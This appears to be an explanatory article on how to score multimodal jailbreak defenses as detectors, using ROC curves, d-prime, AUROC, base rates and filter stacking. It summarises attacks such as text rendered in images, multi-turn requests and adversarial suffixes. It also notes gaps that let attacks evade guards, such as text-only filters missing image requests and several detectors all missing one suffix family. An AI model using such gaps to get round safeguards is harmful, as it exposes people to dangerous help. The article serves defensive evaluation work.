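# Measuring Multimodal Jailbreak Defenses as Detectors

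## The four outcomes of a jailbreak defense and the usual scores

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, audio or video as input. Developers train such models to refuse requests for seriously harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get that help anyway. A defense is anything added to a model to stop jailbreaks. Every defense makes two kinds of error, letting some harmful requests through and blocking some harmless ones. Most research papers report the attack success rate (ASR) as their main score. ASR is the share of harmful requests in a test that end in an answer judged harmful. It leaves out harmless requests, so a defense can improve its score just by refusing more. Medical researchers had the same problem with diagnostic tests, which can find every sick patient by calling everyone sick. Their method of counting a test's correct and incorrect results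 can be used for jailbreak defenses with almost no changes.

The simplest multimodal jailbreak puts words into a picture. If a model refuses a typed request for instructions to do something illegal, the attacker can upload the same request as black text on a white image and type only a harmless-looking line asking the model to answer the question shown. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *FigStep*, used this kind of attack and reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 82.5% on six open-source models, which they attributed to weak safety training on visual input. Later models resist it better. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, measured an ASR of 4.2% for the same attack on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but still 28% to 51% on five open models. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because they used a stricter definition of success than *FigStep* did, requiring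 the answer to be harmful, responsive and reasonably detailed.

### Where a defense acts

An input filter sits in front of the model. It is often a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the input and passes it on or blocks it. Other input defenses change the image before the model sees it. *SHIELD* (2025) lists captioning the image, smoothing out pixel noise and masking irrelevant patches. JailGuard, a detector used in many multimodal comparisons, makes altered copies of an input, runs them through the model and blocks the input if the answers diverge too much. JailGuard's premise, as *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains, is that jailbreaks are more fragile than ordinary questions.

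A safety prompt tells the model to watch for harmful requests and refuse them; AdaShield is the usual example. Detectors based on internal signals examine the model's activations while it processes the input. HiddenDetect, for instance, measures how closely those activations resemble the ones associated with refusal. Further training changes the model itself, as VLGuard does by fine-tuning on safe and unsafe image-text pairs. An output filter withholds or rewrites an answer after the model has written it.

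A filter can't detect harmful content in input it doesn't read. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to a model, first as typed text and then as pictures of the same text. WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked all 100 typed requests and none of the pictures. The text-only version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 typed requests and none of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 99 of each.

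### The two-by-two table

An input is either an attack or benign, and the defended system either blocks it or answers it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Attack | Benign input |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | True positive: a caught attack | False positive: a false alarm |
| Answered | False negative: a missed attack | True negative: a served user |

The detection rate is the number of blocked attacks divided by the total number of attacks. Other fields call it the true positive rate, recall or sensitivity. The false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the number of blocked benign inputs divided by the total number of benign inputs. Specificity is one minus this rate. Precision is the number of blocked attacks divided by the total number of blocked inputs, so it depends on the base rate, the share of attacks among all inputs. Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, their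 harmonic mean.

Many detectors give each input a score and block inputs that score above a threshold. Each threshold gives one pair of detection rate and false-alarm rate, called an operating point. The ROC curve joins the operating points for all thresholds.

To fill in the table, an evaluator needs a rule for what counts as "blocked". A guard model gives an explicit verdict, but for a safety prompt or a retrained model, the evaluator has to judge whether the final answer is a refusal, and any mistakes in that judgment carry into the table. Nian and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for refusal phrases and counted each refusal as a prediction of "harmful". *DoubtProbe* (2026) likewise defines both ASR and the false positive rate on the system's final output.

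Scoring the final output measures what matters to the user, who does not care which component refused, but it credits the defense with refusals that the model would have made on its own. Zhang and colleagues counted the guard's refusals and the model's refusals separately on the open model InternVL3-8B, with the harmful request in the image. With a multimodal guard, all 100 responses were refusals, and the guard produced 99 of them. With a text-only guard, 91 of 100 responses were refusals, and the model produced all 91. Counting the two separately takes no extra work, because a guard that blocks replaces the model's answer with a fixed refusal text.

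For attacks, the "answered" row also combines harmful and harmless answers. A model can answer a harmful request harmlessly, by giving general safety information or by missing the point, and ASR does not count such an answer as a success for the attacker. One minus ASR therefore includes both refusals and harmless answers. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for multimodal models, separates the two. GPT-5 had a higher share of non-harmful outputs than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of GPT-5's were refusals.

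### What counts as a positive

An evaluator can count a harmful request, a jailbreak attempt or a harmful answer as an "attack", the positive class in the table, and this choice changes which column some inputs fall in. An undisguised harmful request is a positive for a filter meant to detect harm, but arguably not for one meant to detect jailbreak tricks. A riddle shown as text in an image has the form of a typographic jailbreak but is harmless. If the model refuses a jailbreak attempt on its own, an output filter that passes the refusal has made no error, while an input filter that passed the same prompt has missed an attack.

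*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this changes the scores. In its tests on text-only models, Llama Guard checked both requests and answers for 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had used in the wild. When it read the requests, it let 56.3% through, a detection rate of about 44%. When it read the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its pass rate was 6.1%, which looks like 94% detection. But the undefended model gave harmful answers to only 7.8% of these prompts. The pass rate equals the ASR for every answer-reading guard in the comparison, so it evidently counts only the harmful answers that got past the guard. Llama Guard lowered the ASR from 7.8% to 6.1%, which means it stopped about 22% of the harmful answers.

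The same guard on the same prompts can therefore have a detection rate of 44%, 94% or 22%. Its protection barely changed, with an ASR of 6.2% when it checked requests and 6.1% when it checked answers. A detection rate is nearly meaningless unless it comes with a definition of a positive. For comparing input filters, the natural choice is the jailbreak attempt. Nian and colleagues count attempts as positives and ordinary image questions from the MM-Vet test as negatives.

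### From ASR to the detection rate

An attack on a filtered model succeeds only if the filter passes it and the model then gives a harmful answer. If the filter's misses are independent of the model's own refusals, the model falls for the attacks that slip through as often as it falls for attacks in general. Then

defended ASR = (1 − detection rate) × undefended ASR.

If the filter lowers the ASR from 60% to 12%, a fifth of the attacks got past it, so the detection rate is 80%. If the undefended ASR were 20%, a defended ASR of 12% would mean a detection rate of only 40%. A defended ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended one.

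Zhang and colleagues' image experiment gives a rough multimodal check. On Pixtral-12B, which complies with many of the image requests, the multimodal guard cut ASR from 60% to 2%, which implies 97% detection. That is close to the guard's result in front of a different model, where it blocked 99 of 100 image requests. With the two text-only guards, ASR was 59% and 61%, as expected of filters that detect nothing.

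Independence is an assumption, though, and often a poor one. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, whose experiments are text-only, give the exact version for two layers that see the same input. Write p₁ and p₂ for the chance that an attack gets past each layer alone, and ρ for the correlation between the two failures:

ASR = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here the filter is one layer and the model's own refusals are the other. If a filter with 80% detection sits in front of a model with 60% undefended ASR, the defended ASR is 12% at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.3, where the attacks that fool the filter also tend to fool the model, it is about 18%. Applying the simple formula backwards to that result would give a detection rate of 70% instead of 80%.

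A real guard's ASR can be higher or lower than the simple formula predicts. On the 1,000 text prompts that Wang and colleagues used, one version of SelfDefend, a guard that first works out the intent of a request, let 28.5% through, and its measured ASR of 2.2% matched the prediction. For Llama Guard on requests, the formula predicts 4.4%, but they measured 6.2%. Against ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, WildGuard's measured ASR was 15.0%, lower than the predicted 17.2%.

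Even where independence fails, the relative fall in ASR for a filter that passes inputs on unchanged is the detection rate among the attacks that would have succeeded. Deployers arguably want this number, but it becomes very noisy when the model already refuses nearly everything. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the undefended ASR for Zhang and colleagues' image requests was 6%. ASR was 0% with a guard that blocked 99 of 100 requests and 4% with guards that blocked none, a difference of only four percentage points.

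The formula does not apply to safety prompts, further training or defenses that alter the image, because these have no separate filter. Measuring layers one at a time also does not predict the performance of a whole stack well. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven text-only safeguards and found that the stack was weaker than the product of the individual results suggested. Its false refusal rate was also higher, at 83% against a predicted 60%.

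### What refusals leave out

Over-refusal, the refusal of a request that should have been answered, is the most visible drawback of a defense and the easiest to count. A defense can also make answers worse, but the benign column of the table records only whether users got an answer. ECSO, a defense for vision-language models, has the model check its own first answer for harm. If the answer fails the check, the model writes a caption of the image and answers again from the caption alone. When this happens with a harmless question, the user still gets an answer, so a count of refusals shows no error. But an answer produced without the image may be useless if the question is about a small label on a chart. Smoothing or masking the image carries a similar risk, and further training can shift every answer the model gives.

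A defense can also delay answers. In Wang and colleagues' text-only comparison, GuardReasoner had the lowest average ASR, 13.5%, when it checked requests, but it also had one of the two longest delays because it reasons at length before each verdict. Most of the other guards added no more than about half a second. The same guard takes longer to check answers than requests because an output filter has to wait for the model to finish, and JailGuard has to run the model on several copies of each input. Utility in the full sense is how well the defended model does ordinary tasks. A paper that reports "utility" only as a false positive rate, as Wang and colleagues do (they list delay and memory use separately), leaves out the quality of the answers.

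### Two defenses and a model that always refuses

Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, and the undefended model answers every input and gives a harmful answer to every attack. Its ASR is 100%, so a filter's detection rate is one minus the defended ASR. Defense A has an ASR of 5% and blocks 30% of benign inputs. Defense B has an ASR of 20% and blocks 2% of benign inputs. The third defense is a model that refuses every input.

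| | ASR | Attacks blocked | Benign inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defense A | 5% | 950 | 300 |
| Defense B | 20% | 800 | 20 |
| No defense | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The useless model ranks first by ASR. A ranks second, stopping 150 more attacks than B but also refusing 280 more harmless inputs. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each type of error does. An ROC curve is needed to tell whether A is a better detector than B or just a stricter one.

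Published comparisons closely resemble this table without its last column. Jia and colleagues compare thirteen input and output defenses on GPT-4o by ASR alone. JailGuard lowers ASR the most against CS-DJ, an attack that distracts the model with altered images, from 23.0% to 3.1%. AdaShield-S, a fixed safety prompt, lowers it the most against FigStep, from 9.7% to 1.3%. Other papers report some errors on harmless inputs. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that JailGuard raised false alarms on 44.5% of harmless multimodal inputs chosen to look suspicious, and that every other multimodal detector in the comparison exceeded 10%. Nian and colleagues found that about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's refusals under AdaShield-S were responses to benign inputs. These figures come from different models and test sets, so they cannot simply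 be added to Jia and colleagues' comparison, but they are reason enough not to read its ranking as a ranking of detectors.

Some recent papers report both safety and utility. *TERM* (2026) plots defense success against over-refusal for each method, and *AlcaTRAz* (2026) evaluates the two together because a defense can improve one at the expense of the other. Real defenses can also come close to the always-refusing model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the configuration with the best safety score on Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of matched benign inputs.

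## How ROC analysis separates stricter defenses from better ones

Defense A blocked 95% of attacks and 30% of benign inputs, while defense B blocked 80% of attacks and 2% of benign inputs. A may have blocked more attacks only because it is stricter, and it may be no better than B at telling attacks from benign inputs, and perhaps worse. ROC analysis measures that ability separately from strictness. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can pick out a signal from noise.

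### Drawing the curve

Medical imaging offers a small example with real data. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, used one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients, of whom 51 had a disease and 58 did not. The ratings ran from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Three diseased patients got a 1 and two patients without disease got a 5, so no cutoff separates the groups perfectly. Each possible cutoff gives its own pair of rates:

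| Call abnormal if the rating is | Diseased patients found | Others flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 of 51 | 2 of 58 | 65% | 3% |
| 4 or more | 44 of 51 | 13 of 58 | 86% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 46 of 51 | 19 of 58 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 or more | 48 of 51 | 25 of 58 | 94% | 43% |
| 1 or more | 51 of 51 | 58 of 58 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It joins the points, starting at (0%, 0%), which represents a reader who never calls an image abnormal.

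The procedure for a guard model is the same, with the guard's score in place of the rating. The evaluator sorts all test inputs from most to least suspicious and works down the list. Each attack moves the curve up one step, and each benign input moves it one step to the right. Provost and Fawcett point out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that the evaluator has to process inputs with equal scores together, because otherwise the curve would depend on the arbitrary order of the ties. A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives a single point between the bottom-left and top-right corners.

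The same reader looking at the same images can have a detection rate of 65% or 94%, depending on the decision threshold. *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* explains that no single pair of sensitivity and specificity values describes a diagnostic test, because both depend on an arbitrary choice of threshold. The ROC curve shows how they vary across all thresholds.

Suppose the developers of defense B release a new version and report that its ASR has fallen from 20% to 5%. They may have lowered the threshold, so the filter blocks less suspicious inputs that it used to let through. The operating point then moves up and to the right along the same curve, with more false alarms. Or they may have trained a better filter, which gives attacks higher scores relative to benign inputs. The whole curve then rises, and the filter can catch 95% of attacks while still blocking only 2% of benign inputs.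 The ASR is 5% in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which change the developers made.

### d′ and the criterion

With a full set of scores, an evaluator can draw both curves and look. Papers often give only one operating point per defense, and then comparing A with B as detectors takes an assumption about the shape of the curves. The usual one in signal detection theory is that benign scores and attack scores both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with the same variance. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and it follows from a single operating point:

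d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(2%) is about −2.05. d′ is about 2.17 for A and about 2.90 for B, so under this assumption B is the better detector, although its ASR is four times as high.

Strictness has its own number, the criterion:

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

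The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two means. A has a criterion of about −0.56, so its threshold lies on the benign side of the midpoint and it blocks readily. B has a criterion of about 0.61, so its threshold lies on the attack side. Moving along an ROC curve changes c but not d′, whereas a better detector has a higher d′.

Since d′ determines the whole curve, it also allows a comparison at equal false-alarm rates:

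| False-alarm rate | Detection rate on A's curve | Detection rate on B's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 42% |
| 1% | 44% | 72% |
| 2% | 55% | 80% |
| 5% | 70% | 89% |
| 30% | 95% | 99% |

B would catch about 99% of attacks at A's 30% false-alarm rate. It would match A's 95% detection rate while blocking only about 11% of benign inputs.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption of equal variances. Suppose attack scores are 1.9 times as spread out as benign scores, and their mean is 3.66 benign standard deviations higher. A single detector with those scores passes through both operating points, (30%, 95%) and (2%, 80%), so A and B could be the same filter at two thresholds. Such a spread is plausible for a test set that mixes crude attacks with subtle ones.

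Evidence on the Gaussian shape is mixed. Hanley and McNeil judged that extensive data from psychophysics and medical imaging fit it reasonably well, but warned that scores from a statistical model may not fit it. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) notes that the measured curves of such classifiers commonly dip below the line of random guessing near one end, which two Gaussians of equal variance never produce. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors on text-only models. For several kinds of attack, they measured far less detection at a low false-alarm rate than an equal-variance Gaussian curve would have predicted.

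Small samples make d′ even less reliable. If B's 2% came from 100 benign inputs, B had two false alarms. One would have given a d′ of 3.2, and three would have given 2.7. A filter with no false alarms in the test has an infinite d′. So d′ is too rough to rank filters with similar values, but a gap like the one between A and B is a good reason to ask the developers for their scores.

### Youden's J

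Youden's J is simpler and needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. It is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives 0.65 for A and 0.78 for B. J does assume something about costs, however. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost of a detector as

A defense's expected cost per input is (share of attacks) × (1 − detection rate) × (cost of a miss) + (share of benign inputs) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm).

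Two operating points have the same expected cost if the line joining them has the slope

(cost of a false alarm × share of benign inputs) / (cost of a miss × share of attacks).

Points with equal J lie on lines of slope 1, so ranking by J assumes that this ratio is 1, meaning that the greater harm of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of attacks. A miss must then be as harmful as a false alarm if half of all inputs are attacks, 99 times as harmful if one in 100 is, and 9,999 times as harmful if one in 10,000 is. There is no obvious reason why the harm of a successful jailbreak would grow in proportion to the number of harmless users.

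In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) objects on these grounds to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the highest J on a curve. He calls the cost assumption behind it almost certainly inappropriate, because people make it for convenience without considering how serious each error is. In the CT ratings, for example, J is 0.61 if only a rating of 5 counts as abnormal and 0.64 if a 4 counts too, so choosing the highest J means choosing the looser cutoff, which raises the false-alarm rate from 3% to 22%.

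### Comparing defenses with one operating point each

Safety prompts and further training usually have no adjustable threshold, so each gives a single point on the ROC plot. A system that never blocks sits in the lower left corner, one that always blocks in the upper right, and a perfect detector in the upper left. One defense dominates another if it catches at least as many attacks with no more false alarms, and does better on at least one of the two. A dominant defense is better regardless of the base rate or how much each type of error matters, but dominance is uncommon. In a comparison Hand cites, a single classifier dominated across the whole ROC plot on only one of ten datasets. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

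The diagonal from the lower left to the upper right corner represents random guessing. A filter that blocks 30% of inputs at random also blocks 30% of attacks, which lowers the ASR by 30% even though the filter can't detect anything. Some high safety scores are less impressive against this baseline. For example, Zhang and colleagues' safest configuration on Gemini models refused at least 74% of matched benign inputs. Random refusal at that rate would have stopped the same share of attacks.

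For a model that already refuses some requests, the chance line should start at the undefended model's operating point. Suppose a model refuses 40% of attacks and 3% of benign inputs, and a safety prompt raises these rates to 70% and 50%. If every answered attack succeeds, the ASR has halved, from 60% to 30%. But randomly refusing 48% of the inputs the model used to answer would give refusal rates of 69% and 50%, so the safety prompt has added almost no discrimination. This check requires only the refusal rates of the undefended and defended models, with no assumption about scores.

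A system can also combine two defenses by flipping a weighted coin for each input to decide which one handles it. Provost and Fawcett prove that this method can reach any point on the straight line between the two defenses' operating points. For example, sending 29% of inputs to A and the rest to B gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of about 84%. Drawing the lines between all pairs of operating points, including the two corners, and keeping the upper boundary gives the convex hull. A detector below the hull is never the best choice, whatever the costs or base rate.

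Neither A nor B dominates a defense C that catches 85% of attacks with 15% false alarms, because A has more false alarms and B catches fewer attacks. But a mix of A and B with 15% false alarms catches 87%, so C lies below the hull. The hull doesn't rank A against B, since both lie on it. Without the Gaussian assumption, B is only guaranteed to reach about 86% detection at a 30% false-alarm rate, by mixing it with blanket refusal. A catches 95% at that rate, so the claim that B is the better detector depends on the assumed shape of B's curve.

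Randomly mixing two filters is more useful for comparing defenses than as a deployed defense, because an attacker who can resend a blocked prompt gets a new random choice of filter each time and will eventually reach the laxer one.

Many deployers have a maximum false-alarm rate in mind. Provost and Fawcett describe a rule for this case, the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which selects the detector with the highest detection rate among those that stay within the limit. On a plot of full ROC curves, this is the detector whose curve is highest along a vertical line drawn at the limit. The best detector can change with the limit because curves often cross.

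### AUROC and its critics

Papers that do have full curves often reduce each one to AUROC, the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, with a tie counting as half. Hanley and McNeil, who credit this result to Green and Swets, stress that the proof assumes nothing about the form of the distributions. The CT data contain 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of a diseased and a non-diseased patient, and the reader ranked 89.3% of them correctly, counting ties as half. With only 109 patients, the standard error was 3.2 percentage points. Under the Gaussian assumption, A would have an AUROC of 0.94 and B 0.98.

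AUROC is also the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, which is its main weakness for security work. No one would run a chatbot filter that blocks 60% of harmless questions, yet that part of the curve counts as much as any other. The part below a 1% false-alarm rate can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that catches no attacks up to that rate and all of them beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.99 and be useless to a deployer with a 1% limit.

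Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found a case of this kind in privacy research. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. One simple method guesses "yes" when the model's error on the example is low. On a standard image classifier, it was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but at false-alarm rates below 20% it did no better than chance. Among the 1% of examples that looked most like training data, its guesses were right only 48% of the time, while among the 1% that looked least like it, they were always right. A jailbreak detector with the same pattern would be good at clearing harmless inputs but very poor at confidently identifying attacks, and AUROC weights both abilities equally.

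Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) described another difficulty in a study of computer-assisted detection in CT scans of the colon, where readers' confidence scores clustered in two groups. Most of the area under the fitted ROC curve came from stretches with no patient data, and the area changed with the curve-fitting method. Guard models whose scores pile up near 0 and 1 could cause the same problem.

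Hand raises a more fundamental objection to AUROC. If a deployer knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, one threshold gives the lowest loss. A deployer who is unsure can find the lowest loss for each possible ratio of the two harms and take a weighted average. Hand shows that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that depend on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUROC is then like making a different assumption for each about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, although the harm of a missed attack doesn't depend on which filter missed it. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector.

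Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that AUROC is perfectly coherent as a measure of ranking. They add that Hand's result depends on always using the best threshold, which they consider too optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best one later. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen input, and every balance between the two errors is equally likely, the expected loss is

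(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

The weights no longer depend on the detector, so the comparison is fair. The drawback is that even a perfect detector has a loss of 1/4, because random thresholds are often bad.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) answer that the problem remains even when costs are left out. If scores are class probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 should be equally likely for every classifier, but AUROC averages over thresholds set by the scores of randomly chosen inputs, which makes 0.9 more likely for some classifiers than for others. They accept AUROC for screening, where a deployer will flag a fixed share of all inputs but does not yet know what share. A moderation team with limited staff is in roughly that position. Even then, using AUROC means assuming that flagging 90% of traffic is no less likely than flagging 1%, and they consider such an assumption rarely if ever appropriate.

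The two sides disagree about how the user will set the threshold, and Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) sensibly conclude that the evaluation should match what the user knows about the operating conditions. A deployer of a jailbreak filter usually knows that false alarms must be rare. Flach and colleagues are right that thresholds go wrong in practice, but that is a reason to test the chosen threshold on new data, not to average over thresholds that nobody would choose. AUROC is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether a score carries any information.

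Two alternatives stay within the useful range. Partial AUROC measures the area only up to a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is a single point on the curve, and McNeil and Hanley (1984) described it for diagnostic tests, along with a way to calculate its confidence limits. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting it at very low false-alarm rates, such as 0.1%, together with the full curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low end. *LeakBoost* (2026), also on membership inference, treats both measures as primary and AUROC as a supplement. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to interpret, but it can depend on very few inputs. With 1,000 benign test inputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is a single input. Partial AUROC is steadier because it averages over a range.

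### What stacking filters does

Developers often run several filters in a row and block an input if any of them flags it. If two filters each have B's operating point and make independent errors, both miss an attack with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the pair detects 96% of attacks. A benign input passes both with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, so the pair's false-alarm rate is 3.96%.

Blocking when either filter fires is stricter than using one filter, and it also performs better. Under the Gaussian assumption, a single filter with its threshold lowered to give the same 3.96% false-alarm rate would reach only 87% detection. Blocking only when both filters fire also outperforms a single filter. It gives 64% detection with 0.04% false alarms, while a single filter would reach about 32% at the same false-alarm rate.

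The gain shrinks quickly when the filters tend to miss the same attacks. The next table keeps the false alarms independent and varies only the correlation between the misses:

| Setup | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 80% | 2% |
| Two filters, independent misses | 96% | 3.96% |
| Two filters, correlation of 0.5 between misses | 88% | 3.96% |
| Two filters, identical misses | 80% | 3.96% |
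| One filter with a lower threshold | 87% | 3.96% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second filter is barely better than lowering the first filter's threshold. When both filters miss the same attacks, the second only adds false alarms. All three stacks have an ASR no higher than a single filter's, so a comparison by ASR alone would never favor the single filter.

Filters' misses are usually not independent, because attacks come in families and a filter rarely has the same chance of catching each attack. One that detects 80% of attacks overall may catch nearly everything in four families and nothing in a fifth, and a second filter with similar training data or inputs is likely to have the same gap. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, WildGuard and the text-only Llama Guard 3 both missed all 100 harmful requests shown as pictures, so stacking them would still have caught none.

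Tehabsim and colleagues found a shared gap of this kind on text-only models. They set four detectors that read a model's internal signals to a false-alarm rate of about 1%. On Llama-2, the detectors' average detection rates over twelve attack families ranged from 8% to 36%, and multiplying their miss rates would suggest that together they catch about 60% of attacks. But on both Llama-2 and Llama-3, all four missed every prompt from SAA, a family that adds an adversarial suffix to the request, so an attacker who knew this could use SAA every time.

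A much cruder filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, closed the gap by catching every SAA prompt on both models, though it caught only 16% to 17% of attacks on average across the families. Filters that miss different families can even together catch more attacks than the independence formula predicts. An evaluator has to run the whole stack on each family and on benign inputs to find out which case applies, because the separate detection rates don't show which attacks the filters all miss.

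## Base rates and the costs of the two errors

ROC curves don't show how common attacks are. The detection rate is measured only on attacks and the false-alarm rate only on benign inputs, so neither changes when attacks become rarer. Precision, the share of blocked inputs that really were attacks, falls because it depends on how many inputs of each kind there are. A filter with excellent precision in a test can therefore be wrong nearly every time it blocks something in use, where attacks may be much rarer.

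### From the two rates to precision

Bayes' theorem converts the chance that a filter blocks an attack into the chance that a blocked input is an attack:

P(attack | blocked) = P(attack) × P(blocked | attack) / P(blocked).

The left side is precision. On the right, P(attack) is the base rate and P(blocked | attack) is the detection rate. Every blocked input is either a caught attack or a false alarm, so P(blocked) is the sum of those two cases:

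precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate).

On a test set that is half attacks, defense A (95% detection, 30% false alarms) has a precision of 76% and defense B (80% and 2%) has 98%. Now suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack and each filter reads a million inputs:

| | Attacks blocked, of 1,000 | Benign inputs blocked, of 999,000 | Precision |
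|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 950 | 299,700 | 0.3% |
| Defense B | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |

B now blocks 25 harmless inputs for every attack it catches, although the filter has not changed. Expecting 98% of its blocks to be correct in deployment because 98% were correct in the test is the base-rate fallacy.

Catching more attacks would hardly raise B's precision, which would still be only 4.8% if B caught all of them. At 80% detection, B's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.08% for half of its blocks to be right.

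The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, is 3.2 for A and 40 for B. A block multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by this ratio. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about tools for predicting violence, derives the minimum ratio for any desired precision. If 3% of people will commit the violent act, a tool needs a ratio of at least 32 for half of its flags to be right. B's ratio is above that minimum, but at one attack per 1,000 inputs, the minimum for the same precision is 999.

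Very low false-alarm rates raise precision to a useful level. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defense against deceptive interactions that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99.9% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.4% when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, because attacks make up a larger share of those. A chatbot provider could similarly run its strictest filter only on questions about dangerous subjects.

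### Scores that change with the test mix

F1 combines precision and recall, so it also depends on the share of attacks in the test. A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, which gives

F1 = 2 × base rate / (1 + base rate).

That is 0.67 on a half-attack test set. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of text filters, use 1,100 harmful requests and 300 benign ones to test input moderation, so 78.6% of the inputs are harmful. Blocking everything would earn an F1 of 0.88 there. With the same mix, A would also overtake B:

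| Share of attacks | F1 of A | F1 of B | F1 of blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Waibl and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting detection and false-alarm rates separately. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, fails in the opposite direction. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that never blocks anything has an accuracy of 99.9%, higher than B's 98.0%.

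The detection rate, false-alarm rate, AUROC, d′ and Youden's J don't depend on the share of attacks in the data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) states that precision, unlike the detection and false-alarm rates, doesn't carry over from one pool of data to another. A reader who has both rates can calculate precision for any base rate, but can rarely do so from F1 alone.

The rule assumes that both pools contain the same kinds of attacks and benign inputs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that search text records of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When only the share of difficult benign sessions changed, that precision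 ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Abbasi et al. also audited eleven evaluations of such detectors, none of which varied the share of attacks.

### Does the intrusion-detection argument carry over?

Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago. An intrusion detection system reads a computer's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are correct if the detector catches every attack, and 58% if it catches 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are correct, even with perfect detection.

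Axelsson's longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best of the systems that look for known attack patterns came close to meeting it. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the fallacy persists and that the field still lacks a clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

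The arithmetic applies to any filter, but Axelsson's requirement that at least half of the alarms be right assumes that a person responds to them. His alarms go to a security officer with other duties, and he cites research on plant operators which suggests that most would have lost all trust in a device by the time half its alarms were false. An automatic jailbreak filter blocks requests without anyone having to respond to an alarm. B refuses 2% of harmless requests whether attacks are common or rare, and low precision only means that it refuses many harmless requests for each attack it catches, which may be acceptable. Precision becomes crucial again if a block has further consequences, such as a human review or a suspended account. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, 96% of the reviews that B triggered would concern harmless requests.

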